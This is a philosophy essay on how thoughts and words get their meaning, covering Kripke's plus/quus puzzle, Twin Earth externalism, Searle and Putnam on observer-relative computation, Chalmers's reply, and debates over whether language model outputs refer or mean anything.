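Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a different doubt with a puzzle about arithmetic, because the puzzle concerns thoughts that are fully conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

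Suppose that Jones has done many sums but has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He suggests that she has always used "plus" for a different function, called quus, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

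So 20 ⊕ 30 is 50 and 56 ⊕ 56 is 112, just as in addition, but 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. If Jones meant quus, and wants to go on using the word as she always has, then 125 is wrong.

Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", but he thinks some fact about Jones must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he requires this fact to single out addition from every rival function and to show why Jones is justified in answering 125. The sceptic does not question her memory or arithmetic, and he lets her inspect everything about her past behaviour and states of mind. If she still can't find the fact, he concludes that it does not exist.

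Jones's past use doesn't settle whether she meant plus or quus. Even if she had worked out every sum with both numbers from 0 to 56, all 3,249 of them, plus and quus would give the same answer each time.

Jones might reply that she learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, and never relied on a list of examples. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap formed by joining two others, one of which had at least 57 marbles. If she explains "count" by another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

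She might also appeal to introspection and say that she remembers a special feeling of meaning plus. Kripke asks us to imagine that she gets a distinctive headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign. She could not work out from the headache whether to say 125 or 5. A mental image would not help either, because she would have to apply it to new cases, and there is more than one way to do so. For example, a drawing of a cube can stand for a triangular prism under a suitable method of projection.

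Defenders of the phenomenal theory think this comparison begs the question. They say the experience of meaning plus is unlike a headache, because its content is part of what it is like to have it. Several argue that only experience could settle that Jones means plus, since a Martian who knew every physical fact about her could not tell. The philosopher Adam Pautz points out a drawback of this argument. If her meaning is definite but all the physical facts do not determine it, then experience must be something beyond the physical facts.

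A more direct difficulty is that Jones's experience lasted a few seconds and came before she had ever considered 68 and 57. It is hard to see how a feeling like that could settle the right answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers, as it is supposed to. If the reply is that this is simply how it feels to mean plus, the word "feel" no longer explains anything.

Someone might then drop the appeal to a feeling and say that meaning plus is a basic state, which we cannot explain in terms of anything else. Kripke calls this move desperate. He thinks it leaves the state "completely mysterious", and he doubts that any finite state of mind could resist a quus-like interpretation. His dismissal seems too hasty. Philosophers accept basic facts in other areas, and Colin McGinn, among others, objects that Kripke never shows that meaning cannot be one of them. Paul Boghossian is also sympathetic to the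 idea, at least for thoughts. McDowell and Stroud, who deny that anyone can explain meaning from outside it, reject Kripke's demand for a further fact altogether. But calling the state basic doesn't explain how it guides Jones from 68 + 57 to 125.

Facts that an outsider could check fare no better at first sight. Jones may resemble an adding machine, but a machine gives finitely many answers before it wears out, and whether one of them is a malfunction depends on what its makers intended. Plus is a simpler function than quus, but simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only after we know what fact they are about. The most popular candidate is her disposition to answer 125, which she had before anyone asked. Kripke finds three problems with it:

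- **Her dispositions are finite.** Some numbers are too long for Jones to take in during her lifetime, so she is not disposed to give their sum.
- **She may be disposed to make mistakes.** Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions fixed his meaning, he would mean some other function and 28 would be the correct answer.
- **A disposition concerns what she will say.** Her meaning is supposed to settle what she should say.

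The puzzle extends beyond introspection, since a complete scan of Jones's brain seems to leave the sceptic as much room for doubt as a complete recording of her experiences. The puzzle also applies to thoughts as much as to words because, as Boghossian points out, the argument relies only on features of content, whatever has that content. Anyone who hoped to escape the dilemma by choosing the inner or outer standpoint still has to say what makes it true that Jones means plus.

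### Agreement and repeated steps

Kripke regards the conclusion that nobody ever means anything as "insane and intolerable". In what he calls a sceptical solution, he concedes that no fact about Jones makes "Jones means plus" true and asks instead when people are entitled to say it. They may say it when her answers agree with everyone else's often enough, especially on easy sums, and when her mistakes are not bizarre. The practice is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs to know whether the grocer will count as she does. In a passage that Philosophy Now's *Abbott and Costello meet Wittgenstein* quotes, Kripke adds that people who all gave quus-like answers would share "another form of life".

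This describes well how teachers decide that a child has learned to add, but as a solution it faces the objection that a community has also worked out only finitely many sums. Wright (1984) argues that a community does no better than a solitary speaker at establishing an objective meaning, although it can support a thinner notion of correct use. Boghossian makes the related point that the sceptical solution relies on a rule about when to say "Jones means plus", and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule. Perhaps people have been following a rule to check for agreement until 2050 and toss a coin after that.

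Dispositions may be more promising. To add two numbers on paper, Jones needs only to add two digits at a time, with or without a carried 1. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 such cases, and she can do all of them. For 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. She had these dispositions before she saw the question, which rules out quus as the sceptic first defined it. He has to redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for anyone ever to add.

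Simon Blackburn (1984) answered this version too, arguing that ordinary dispositions are also infinite in a sense, because a fragile glass could break at any number of places and times. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though no glass could survive the journey there. Similarly, the right answer for huge numbers is the one Jones would reach by repeating her steps enough times.

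Boghossian finds the comparison misleading. The glass would have the same nature on Alpha Centauri, but Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat the world chess champion, yet nobody says she has that ability now. The encyclopedia's entry on rule-following adds that repeating a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn assumes what he set out to explain. Dispositionalists could reply that the 200 dispositions are ordinary causal facts, which we can describe without mentioning rules. But they would still have to explain why the correct continuation is the one without an exception far beyond anyone's reach.

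Mistakes remain a problem. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that Jones means plus because she almost always gives the sum in normal situations, which exclude drunkenness, exhaustion and the like. Critics object that Jones might mean some other function and reliably get it wrong. That objection seems weak, because Warren's theory denies that this is possible. The theory has more trouble if Smith forgets to carry even when he is sober and rested. It then seems to imply that he means something else by "plus", whereas most teachers would say he is bad at addition.

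David Lewis suggested a different repair. He says that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before and quadding them isn't, so addition is the more natural thing to mean. This would settle what Jones means for huge numbers if some notion of naturalness covers mathematical functions, which Boghossian doubts. The structure of the world, rather than anything in Jones's own view, would also determine whether she means plus or quus. Some critics think this leaves out her perspective altogether.

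The dispositional account leaves a much smaller gap than the sceptic first claimed, because it can explain why Jones was already set to answer 125. It does not close the gap completely, and it gives no special role to what she can tell by introspection.

### Twin Earth

A speaker's surroundings may also affect what she means. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. People there call it "water" too. Consider a woman on Earth in 1750 and her double on Twin Earth, who have exactly similar experiences and know no modern chemistry. Putnam argued that the woman's word refers to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. On this view, the woman would be wrong if she called a glass of XYZ "water".

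Putnam's example concerned the meanings of words, but many philosophers apply the same reasoning to thoughts, a view called externalism about content. Goldberg (2005) defines it as the thesis that the identity of some attitudes, such as beliefs, depends on the thinker's physical or social environment. Tyler Burge gave the best-known social example in 1979. A patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, but he is mistaken, because doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints. Burge says that if the patient had grown up in a community that used "arthritis" more broadly, he would have had a different belief, and it might have been true.

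Horgan and Tienson accept part of this. When two men look at different barns and each says "That's an old barn", whether each is right depends on the age of the barn he is looking at. Horgan and Tienson call this wide content, since it depends on the surroundings. But they think the men's thoughts also share a narrow content, which experience fixes. For either thought to be true, the thinker must be looking at a real barn, and it must be old. Likewise, the woman and her double both think of the liquid that fills the rivers around them. Horgan and Tienson consider narrow content more basic because it determines what something in the surroundings would have to be like for the thought to refer to it.

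This compromise is reasonable, but it limits what introspection can reveal. The two women would notice the same things if they examined their thoughts, even though only one is thinking about H₂O. If any part of meaning lies outside the head, it seems a person might have to study chemistry to find out what she is thinking.

### A change of meaning that nobody notices

In 1988 Burge described a case that sharpens the worry, and Boghossian turned it into an argument the following year. Suppose someone moves the woman to Twin Earth in her sleep. When she wakes and asks for water, she still means H₂O, because she has spent her life around it. But she stays for many years, drinking the local liquid and talking about it with people there. Externalists generally agree that her word will eventually come to mean XYZ, which philosophers call "twater". She notices no change when this happens. If someone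 keeps moving her between the two planets, leaving her long enough on each, the meaning of her word slowly changes after each move.

While she is on Earth, she thinks that water is wet. *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* (2012) sets out the reasoning from there. To know by reflection that she is thinking this, she would have to rule out that she is thinking that twater is wet. She cannot rule this out by reflection, because everything would seem the same to her. So she does not know by reflection what she is thinking.

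The argument assumes that she has to rule out the possibility of twater. A birdwatcher can know that she is looking at a goldfinch without proving that it isn't a mechanical toy, unless such toys are around. People who have never left Earth may likewise not need to rule out twater. But more ordinary switches do happen. "Chicory" names different salad plants in Britain and America, and someone who moves between them may gradually adopt the local meaning without realising that the word has two.

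Burge replies that a thought about one's own thought takes over the content of the thought it is about. When the woman thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", she thinks the original thought again as part of the larger one, rather than inspecting it and then trying to identify it. So whether "water" means H₂O or XYZ when she thinks that water is wet, it must mean the same when she attributes that thought to herself. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) traces his model to Descartes, who observed that nobody can think "I am now thinking" and be wrong. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* goes further and claims that self-knowledge gives us, if anything, a reason to reject the view that contents depend on the individual alone.

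Burge seems to have shown that externalism leaves such judgements true. It is less clear that he has shown they amount to much knowledge. A lost hiker who says "I am here" is right, because "here" refers to wherever she is, but she still doesn't know where that is.

Boghossian used a case about memory to argue that something is missing. Suppose that the woman thinks on Monday that water is wet and, as Burge claims, knows what she is thinking. Years later, someone tells her that she has been moved between planets, but not when. She cannot say whether Monday's thought was about water or twater, even though she may have forgotten nothing. If people who forget nothing still know what they knew before, then she did not know on Monday what she was thinking.

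The weak point is the assumption that people lose knowledge only by forgetting. Someone who reads the time from a station clock may know that it is noon. If she later hears that the clock often stops, she may no longer know that it was noon when she looked, although she remembers the clock perfectly. The woman could lose her knowledge in the same way when she hears about the planets. Another reply comes from Richardson, who thinks in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* that both sides have overlooked what scientists know about how memory works. What a memory preserves matters because, if the woman's memory of Monday uses her present word "water", its content may have shifted along with the word.

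### Millikan on knowing what one means

Ruth Millikan accepts that externalism limits self-knowledge. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later essays, she attacks what she calls meaning rationalism, the assumption that a rational person can tell just by reflecting whether a thought has a meaning, whether it has only one, and whether two of her thoughts are about the same thing. Millikan thinks these are facts about how a thinker relates to her surroundings (on Millikan's account, they depend on biological functions), so people can be wrong about them without being irrational or confused in their reasoning.

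Suppose a man often sees identical twins around town and takes them for one person, whom he calls Sam. He thinks Sam is left-handed, after seeing one twin write, and that Sam plays the cello, after hearing the other. Each thought seems clear to him. But his concept combines two people, and he could reflect for a lifetime without discovering this. He discovers it when he sees Sam at the bus stop and then finds him already at the library. On Millikan's view, people generally test their concepts this way. If they keep reaching consistent results about a thing by different methods and on different occasions, they have evidence that they are thinking about one real thing.

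Burge could accept all this about the man. When the man thinks "I am thinking that Sam is left-handed", the second-level thought inherits whatever the first one means, including its confusion. Burge's guarantee therefore ensures that the two thoughts match, but the man cannot use it to find out whether "Sam" stands for one person, two or nobody.

### The access that survives

People keep a limited kind of authority over what they are thinking. When someone attributes a present, conscious thought to herself by thinking it, she cannot attribute the wrong content. This holds whatever her surroundings are, and she needs no evidence about them. This authority does not cover what she thought last year, what she believes when she isn't thinking about it, or whether she really hopes for what she tells herself she hopes for.

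Her authority extends somewhat beyond that guaranteed case. Burge distinguishes ordinary mistakes from brute errors, which don't come from "carelessness, malfunction, or irrationality" (quoted in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*). For example, a careful observer with good eyes can mistake a hologram for a picture because she is in unlucky surroundings. Burge thinks that introspective judgements about one's own thoughts can't go wrong in this way. Horgan and Tienson are more cautious. They say that people are especially reliable about their own experiences but can still misjudge them, and that some animals might have meaningful experiences without being able to form any judgement about them. Such an animal's states would mean something to it even though it had no introspective standpoint.

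People cannot claim the final word on whether a meaning has changed, whether two of their thoughts are about the same thing, or what gives a thought its meaning. Outsiders sometimes know more. Someone who watched the woman's journeys and knew some chemistry could tell her that "water" no longer means what it did when she was a child, but she could not confirm this by introspection.

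## Meaning that depends on an observer

When a chemist tells a traveller that her word "water" has changed its meaning, the chemist is reporting something that was already true. Other meanings exist only because people create them, as when two burglars agree that three knocks mean the coast is clear. Searle thinks cognitive scientists confuse these cases when they describe the brain as a computer. He starts by distinguishing kinds of aboutness and concludes that nothing is a computer unless someone treats it as one.

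### Intrinsic, derived and "as if"

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle separates three cases. A walker's belief that it is about to rain has what he calls intrinsic intentionality, which corresponds to original meaning. The sentence "Rain is on the way" in a newspaper has only derived intentionality. When ferns droop in dry weather and recover after a shower, a gardener may say that they want rain. The ferns behave as if they wanted something, but they have no desires, and Searle regards this "as if" intentionality as a manner of speaking.

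Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains of an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" for the word "intrinsic" in Searle's book. Sometimes Searle calls a property intrinsic to physics if physical facts determine it, and sometimes if it can be defined in the terms of physics. Most often he means that the property is real, as opposed to derived, "as if" or observer-relative.

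A property can be intrinsic in one sense and not in another. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, points out that a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone treats it as a pump, although nobody has reduced biological functions to physics. If Putnam is right about Twin Earth, original meaning depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, so it is not "intrinsic" in the everyday sense of lying inside the thing that has it, but it still does not depend on any observer.

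### A thermometer and a printed book

The height of the liquid in a thermometer varies with the temperature whether or not anyone looks. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of connection natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. The numbers printed beside the liquid have derived meaning. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a thermometer so precise that it shows a temperature nobody has ever thought about. The reading still seems to refer to that temperature, because the maker had already intended any number the thermometer showed to refer to a temperature. An owner who says the thermometer "thinks" it is freezing is talking "as if" it had thoughts.

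A printed book has derived meaning too, and that meaning depends on how its words were produced. Lederman and Mahowald consider the word "Shakespeare" in one printed copy of a biography. It refers to the poet because a chain of causes leads back from it to the word the author wrote. If the page blew into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies would also refer to him. But if the wind happened to blow sand into the shape of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sand would refer to nobody, even though a passer-by could read it.

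An unopened copy in a storeroom therefore keeps its meaning without readers, as the Linear B tablets did. Its meaning depends mainly on what people did in the past, which historians can investigate like any other past event. The term "observer-relative" is misleading because it suggests that the meaning changes with whoever is looking.

### Whether a language model's output means anything

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks one whether any mammals can fly, it may answer, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." It is not obvious whether this answer is more like the book or the sand.

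Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, side with the sand. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have attitudes of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. On their interpretation, what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. That judgment would suggest that her intention, rather than her audience's interpretation, determines what "bat" meant.

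They then extend the point to every word. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give them different meanings. The word "boot" refers to footwear in Canada but can refer to a car's storage space in Britain, so a speaker's intention determines which conventions she is using. She cannot choose freely, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to understand the British sense. The attitudes can be implicit, as in a child who speaks well but has no concept of a convention.

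Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case for the second premise on how models work. A model first breaks text into tokens, short strings of characters that often don't match words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The string "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the cricket bat. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. Engineers also train models with the same architecture on brain scans and proteins, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that nothing in the model registers that its vectors stand for language.

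This case is weaker than the first. The vector for "bat" is the same only at the start. As a model processes a sentence, it repeatedly combines each token's vector with those of the tokens around it, so "bat" soon has different vectors in sentences about caves and sentences about cricket. These differences may fall far short of intentions, but they help to tell the two senses apart. A model trained on tokens could also learn about things other than tokens. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that models are too small to memorise most of their training text and must find another way to guess what is missing, which he thinks requires some grasp of meaning.

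Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from models. They think readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". Their paper cites ChatGPT for the average height of a five-year-old boy, which is consistent with this account.

### The externalist reply

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, criticize a related argument, that a model's words cannot refer to anything because the model has only dealt with text. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence falsely credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

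The name in Luke's message refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. It does so even though Luke has met neither Peano nor Gödel and his information fits Gödel better. A model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words can refer even if the model has no experience of the world, and that whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense.

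They do not claim to have settled that question. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether models have such intentions but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would probably say that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is human, so it is easy to credit him with intentions, which are what the two sides disagree about.

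Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but reply that intentions are still necessary. Kripke, one of its founders, said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it for her pet aardvark, her use of the name does not refer to the emperor. They add that a name's causal history can lead back to many people. Millions are called Muhammad, and a history that runs back to all of them does not settle which one a model's sentence is about.

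The aardvark example shows that a word's history alone is not enough to determine its meaning, but it involves someone who has decided to depart from ordinary use. It is less clear that a system needs a positive intention to continue ordinary use. The Muhammad example seems stronger, although the surrounding conversation will often settle who is meant without any further intention.

### New names

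Lederman and Mahowald ask how much meaning a model could produce if it had no beliefs, desires or intentions. On the view they call bibliotechnism, models pass on human knowledge as libraries and printing presses do, so the models' text can only inherit its meaning. The obvious problem is that models produce sentences nobody has written before.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a simple program that picks words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy, so it has inherited meaning. But if the program produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance put the words together. A second program takes this sentence and replaces the name with another one. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They think that modern models similarly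 preserve what they call intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model doesn't respond to intelligibility itself. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language that looked exactly like English but meant something very different, the model would have learned exactly the same things. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the claim that meaning is inherited from the sources. The training text would then have had different meanings, and the model's text could have inherited those, just as two identical photocopiers can copy texts in different languages.

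New names are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became involved with the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody had used it for him there.

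Perhaps the reference comes from people elsewhere in the process. Some models learn from people who rate their answers, but Lederman and Mahowald think that models without this training could also use new names. The developers might have intended the model's words to refer, as the maker of the thermometer did, but they could have built the same model merely to measure how probable sentences are. The user might have intended the words to refer when writing the prompt, but another program might have produced the same prompt at random. Readers might supply the reference, but then it is hard to explain why they don't also supply it for the sand. A frog that croaked only before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain", would be a useful guide to the weather without using an English word.

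The reply about random prompts is open to question. Lederman and Mahowald themselves say that a prompt assembled at random by a program would be as meaningless as the sand. They still have the intuition that a name in the answer would refer to Robespierre, but someone who doesn't share it can say that in ordinary cases the name refers because of the user's intention. They also have some sympathy for the view that the model's other text has inherited meaning while its new names refer to nothing.

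### A view without original meaning

If models had intentions, the new names would be easy to explain. Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretivism (which they call interpretationism) gives some reason to believe that models do have intentions. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The explanation has to be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is a bad explanation because there is no independent way to tell when apples want to fall. A desire for coffee is a much better explanation of someone's trip to a café. If a model has processed a statement that Lu is a professor of French history, attributing that belief to the model may explain its answers far more simply than describing its billions of calculations would.

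Lederman and Mahowald still distinguish basic from inherited meaning. Dennett, one of the main defenders of interpretivism, rejects the corresponding distinction between original and derived meaning. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he argues that people's own meanings are derived, because natural selection designed people much as engineers design machines. On his view, no further fact separates the cases Searle calls intrinsic from those where treating a system as a believer works equally well.

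Dennett is right that the fact that a design process produced something doesn't show that its meanings are second-rate. But calling human meaning "derived" changes the sense of the word. The burglars' knocks get their meaning from people who have thoughts, and natural selection has none. If selection can still give states a meaning, that meaning doesn't depend on an interpreter, so it would count as original in the sense that matters here. Interpretivists must also explain what makes the interpreter's own thoughts meaningful, which is a separate problem.

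### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle's 1980 argument that following formal rules is not enough for meaning assumed that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) withdraws that assumption. Alan Turing defined computation in terms of a machine that writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape, but a laptop contains only voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. The philosopher Ned Block described how to build the same logic from cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, whereas a computer only needs states to which someone can assign the right symbols.

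Searle's first conclusion is that anything is a computer under some description. He argues that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, an early word-processing program. If the wall is big enough, it runs every program, including any program that the brain runs. Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule this out.

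Searle's second conclusion, which he considers deeper, is that symbols exist only relative to someone who treats physical states as symbols. People might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but an object functions as a chair only if someone uses or regards it as one. Similarly, scientists might find a pattern in the brain with the same structure as a program, but this would not show that the brain was computing. Searle makes an exception for a person who consciously follows the steps of long division. Because he thinks computation otherwise depends on an observer, he regards the claim that the brain is a digital computer as lacking a clear sense, rather than as false.

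### Putnam's rock

Putnam gave a more exact version of the first conclusion in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers sets it out and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state. A simple one has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. If it starts in A, its first four states are A, B, A, B. Putnam's example has seven one-minute intervals, but four are enough to show how the argument works.

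Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:04. Let s₁ stand for all the exact physical conditions that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on. Putnam argues that an ordinary object never returns to exactly the same total condition, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. The four sets therefore don't overlap. Now group them:

a = s₁ or s₃

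b = s₂ or s₄

Finally, let a stand for A and b for B.

| Minute | Rock's condition | Group | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | b | B |

The rock has gone through A, B, A, B. Its conditions in the first two minutes don't overlap, so none of them has to count as both A and B, and the observer can group the conditions in any way. Putting s₁ under A and the rest under B gives an automaton that switches once and then stays in B. With enough intervals, the method works for any automaton without inputs. If running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, it seems a rock would have one.

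### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock does not satisfy the right conditionals. To run the automaton, the rock would have to go into b if it were in a, however it came to be in a. The table describes only what happened in four particular minutes. If a hiker had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have entered a condition that is on neither list. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that a and b are artificial groups, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and artificial states that could support it.

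An automaton may also have states that it never enters on a given run. If C is one of these states and the rule takes C to D, a system that runs the automaton must be one that would go to D if it were in C. Nothing in the table corresponds to C, so Putnam has matched a trace, the record of one run, rather than the automaton.

Chalmers then shows that a small change to the example meets both objections. Suppose the system contains a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays at whatever setting it is given. [2, 1] means the second clock state with the dial at 1. With the dial at 1, the four clock states can stand for A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, [1, 2] can stand for C and [2, 2] for D, so if the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D. Any system with these two parts implements every automaton without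 inputs, provided the clock doesn't run out. Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain such parts, so the appeal to counterfactuals does not by itself exclude much.

Inputs make the task harder because the same state must lead to different results depending on the input. A clock that ignores its surroundings cannot do this, but a system can if it records all its inputs, has a dial and shows the right outward behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. If it has a dial and records its inputs, it counts as running a program that laboriously checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. He admits that this is counterintuitive.

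His solution is to require structured parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, and each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules specify how each part's next value depends on the present values and the inputs. An automaton with ten parts, each with two possible values, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 overall states, and the physical parts must respond correctly from each. Very few systems will have the structure a complicated automaton of this kind requires. For Searle's wall to run WordStar, it would have to be able to respond correctly if different keys were pressed, and changing one stored letter would have to leave the others unchanged.

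Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities can matter so much. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument about connections that are idle during a particular run. Blocking one would make some of the conditionals false, but it seems odd that this could change what the system is experiencing. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker result that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited period. These objections are serious for anyone who wants to explain consciousness by computation. They have less force against Chalmers's account of computation itself, because what a system computes can depend on what it would do in other circumstances, even if what it experiences does not.

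### Endicott and Preston on Searle

Endicott concludes that Searle's argument poses little threat to the view that computational states are real, because its key premises need further support. He takes up a referee's distinction between having the capacity to implement a program and implementing it. A wall may have states whose structure matches WordStar's, but it runs the program only if a physical store of the program interacts with the rest of the device in the right way. Endicott also says Searle should consider a system whose parts are disposed to affect one another over time, rather than a momentary slice of a wall. This reply agrees with Chalmers, but it mostly addresses the conclusion that Searle was already willing to give up.

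Preston takes the deeper conclusion more seriously. He thinks "observer" is the wrong word, because neither looking at a machine nor believing that it computes makes it compute. He argues that a laptop computes because designers once assigned 0 and 1 to two kinds of electronic state. He compares this with money. Whether a piece of paper is currency is an objective matter, but it depends on what a central bank did. In the same way, a laptop really is a computer, but only because of that past assignment. If scientists come to say that brains compute, Preston thinks they will be extending the concept for good reasons, not discovering that what goes on in laptops also occurs in nature.

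His version improves on Searle's and also fits the unopened book. But he supports it partly by saying that without an assignment nobody could understand or use a machine's activity as computation. That shows what engineers need to know, but not that the organisation they rely on would be missing without an assignment. If a brain has the kind of structure Chalmers describes, it has that structure whether or not anyone has assigned symbols to its states. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call this computation.

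### What an observer can choose

A single electronic gate shows where the observer's freedom ends. Suppose that its output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

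A gate that computes "and" when high voltage stands for 1 computes "or" when high voltage stands for 0. Preston says the choice is free, which is right, but he goes too far in saying that it makes no difference, because it determines which function the gate computes. Still, no choice of labels makes this gate compute "exactly one of the two". That function gives each answer for two of the four possible inputs, while the gate always gives one answer for three of them and the other answer for one. Searle himself later accepted that not every circuit can serve as an and-gate.

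Shagrir argues in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that theories such as Chalmers's face a problem because one system may implement several automata at once. The gate is a small example of this. Physical structure can rule out most programs and still leave more than one.

An observer can therefore choose the labels and the level of detail at which to describe a system. She can also group its past states as Putnam does, if she claims only to match one run. She cannot choose how the parts affect one another, what they would do with other inputs, or what the designers decided. Premise 3 of the dilemma, that the observer picks the match, is true of the labels but not of the structure.

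The structure still does little to determine what a state is about. The same adding circuit could count money for a bank or sheep for a shepherd. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this point against the suggestion that a model could at least mean "and" by using the word according to the rules of logic. A panel of lights, they argue, could follow the same pattern. If something other than an observer's choice makes a state about money rather than sheep, it has to come from outside the formal pattern, perhaps from the system's history or from what the state does for the system.

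## Why attribution by an observer postpones the explanation

If a banker takes the output of an adding circuit to be a sum of money, that may well settle what the output means. But taking it that way is itself a mental state about money, so the explanation has only moved from the circuit to the banker. For a circuit this is fine, because its meaning is derived and people like the banker really are where it comes from. It becomes a problem when someone offers the same explanation for all meaning:

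A state s means M only because some observer takes s to mean M.

Suppose a theory says that a state s means M only because an observer takes s to mean M. The observer must then be in a state t of taking s to mean M. Since t is about both s and M, t also has a meaning. According to the theory, t has that meaning only because an observer takes it to, which requires a further state, and the theory applies to that state too.

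The series may never end. An endless series need not be absurd, but in this one each state has a meaning only if the next one does, so extending the series, even infinitely, does not explain how any state in it has a meaning at all. Similarly, if everyone wearing a coat in a queue had borrowed it from the person behind, making the queue longer would not explain where the coats came from.

The series may also run in a circle, so that Ann's thoughts mean what Bill takes them to mean, and Bill's mean what Ann takes them to mean. When two friends each tell a host that they will come to a party only if the other does, the host doesn't know whether to expect both or neither. Similarly, the circle leaves open whether Ann and Bill are both thinking about sheep, both thinking about money, or not thinking about anything. A person who interprets only herself forms the smallest such circle.

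If the series of observers ends, the last observer's states must mean something even though nobody interprets them, which is called original meaning. The theory is then false of that observer, and her states are the ones that most need explaining.

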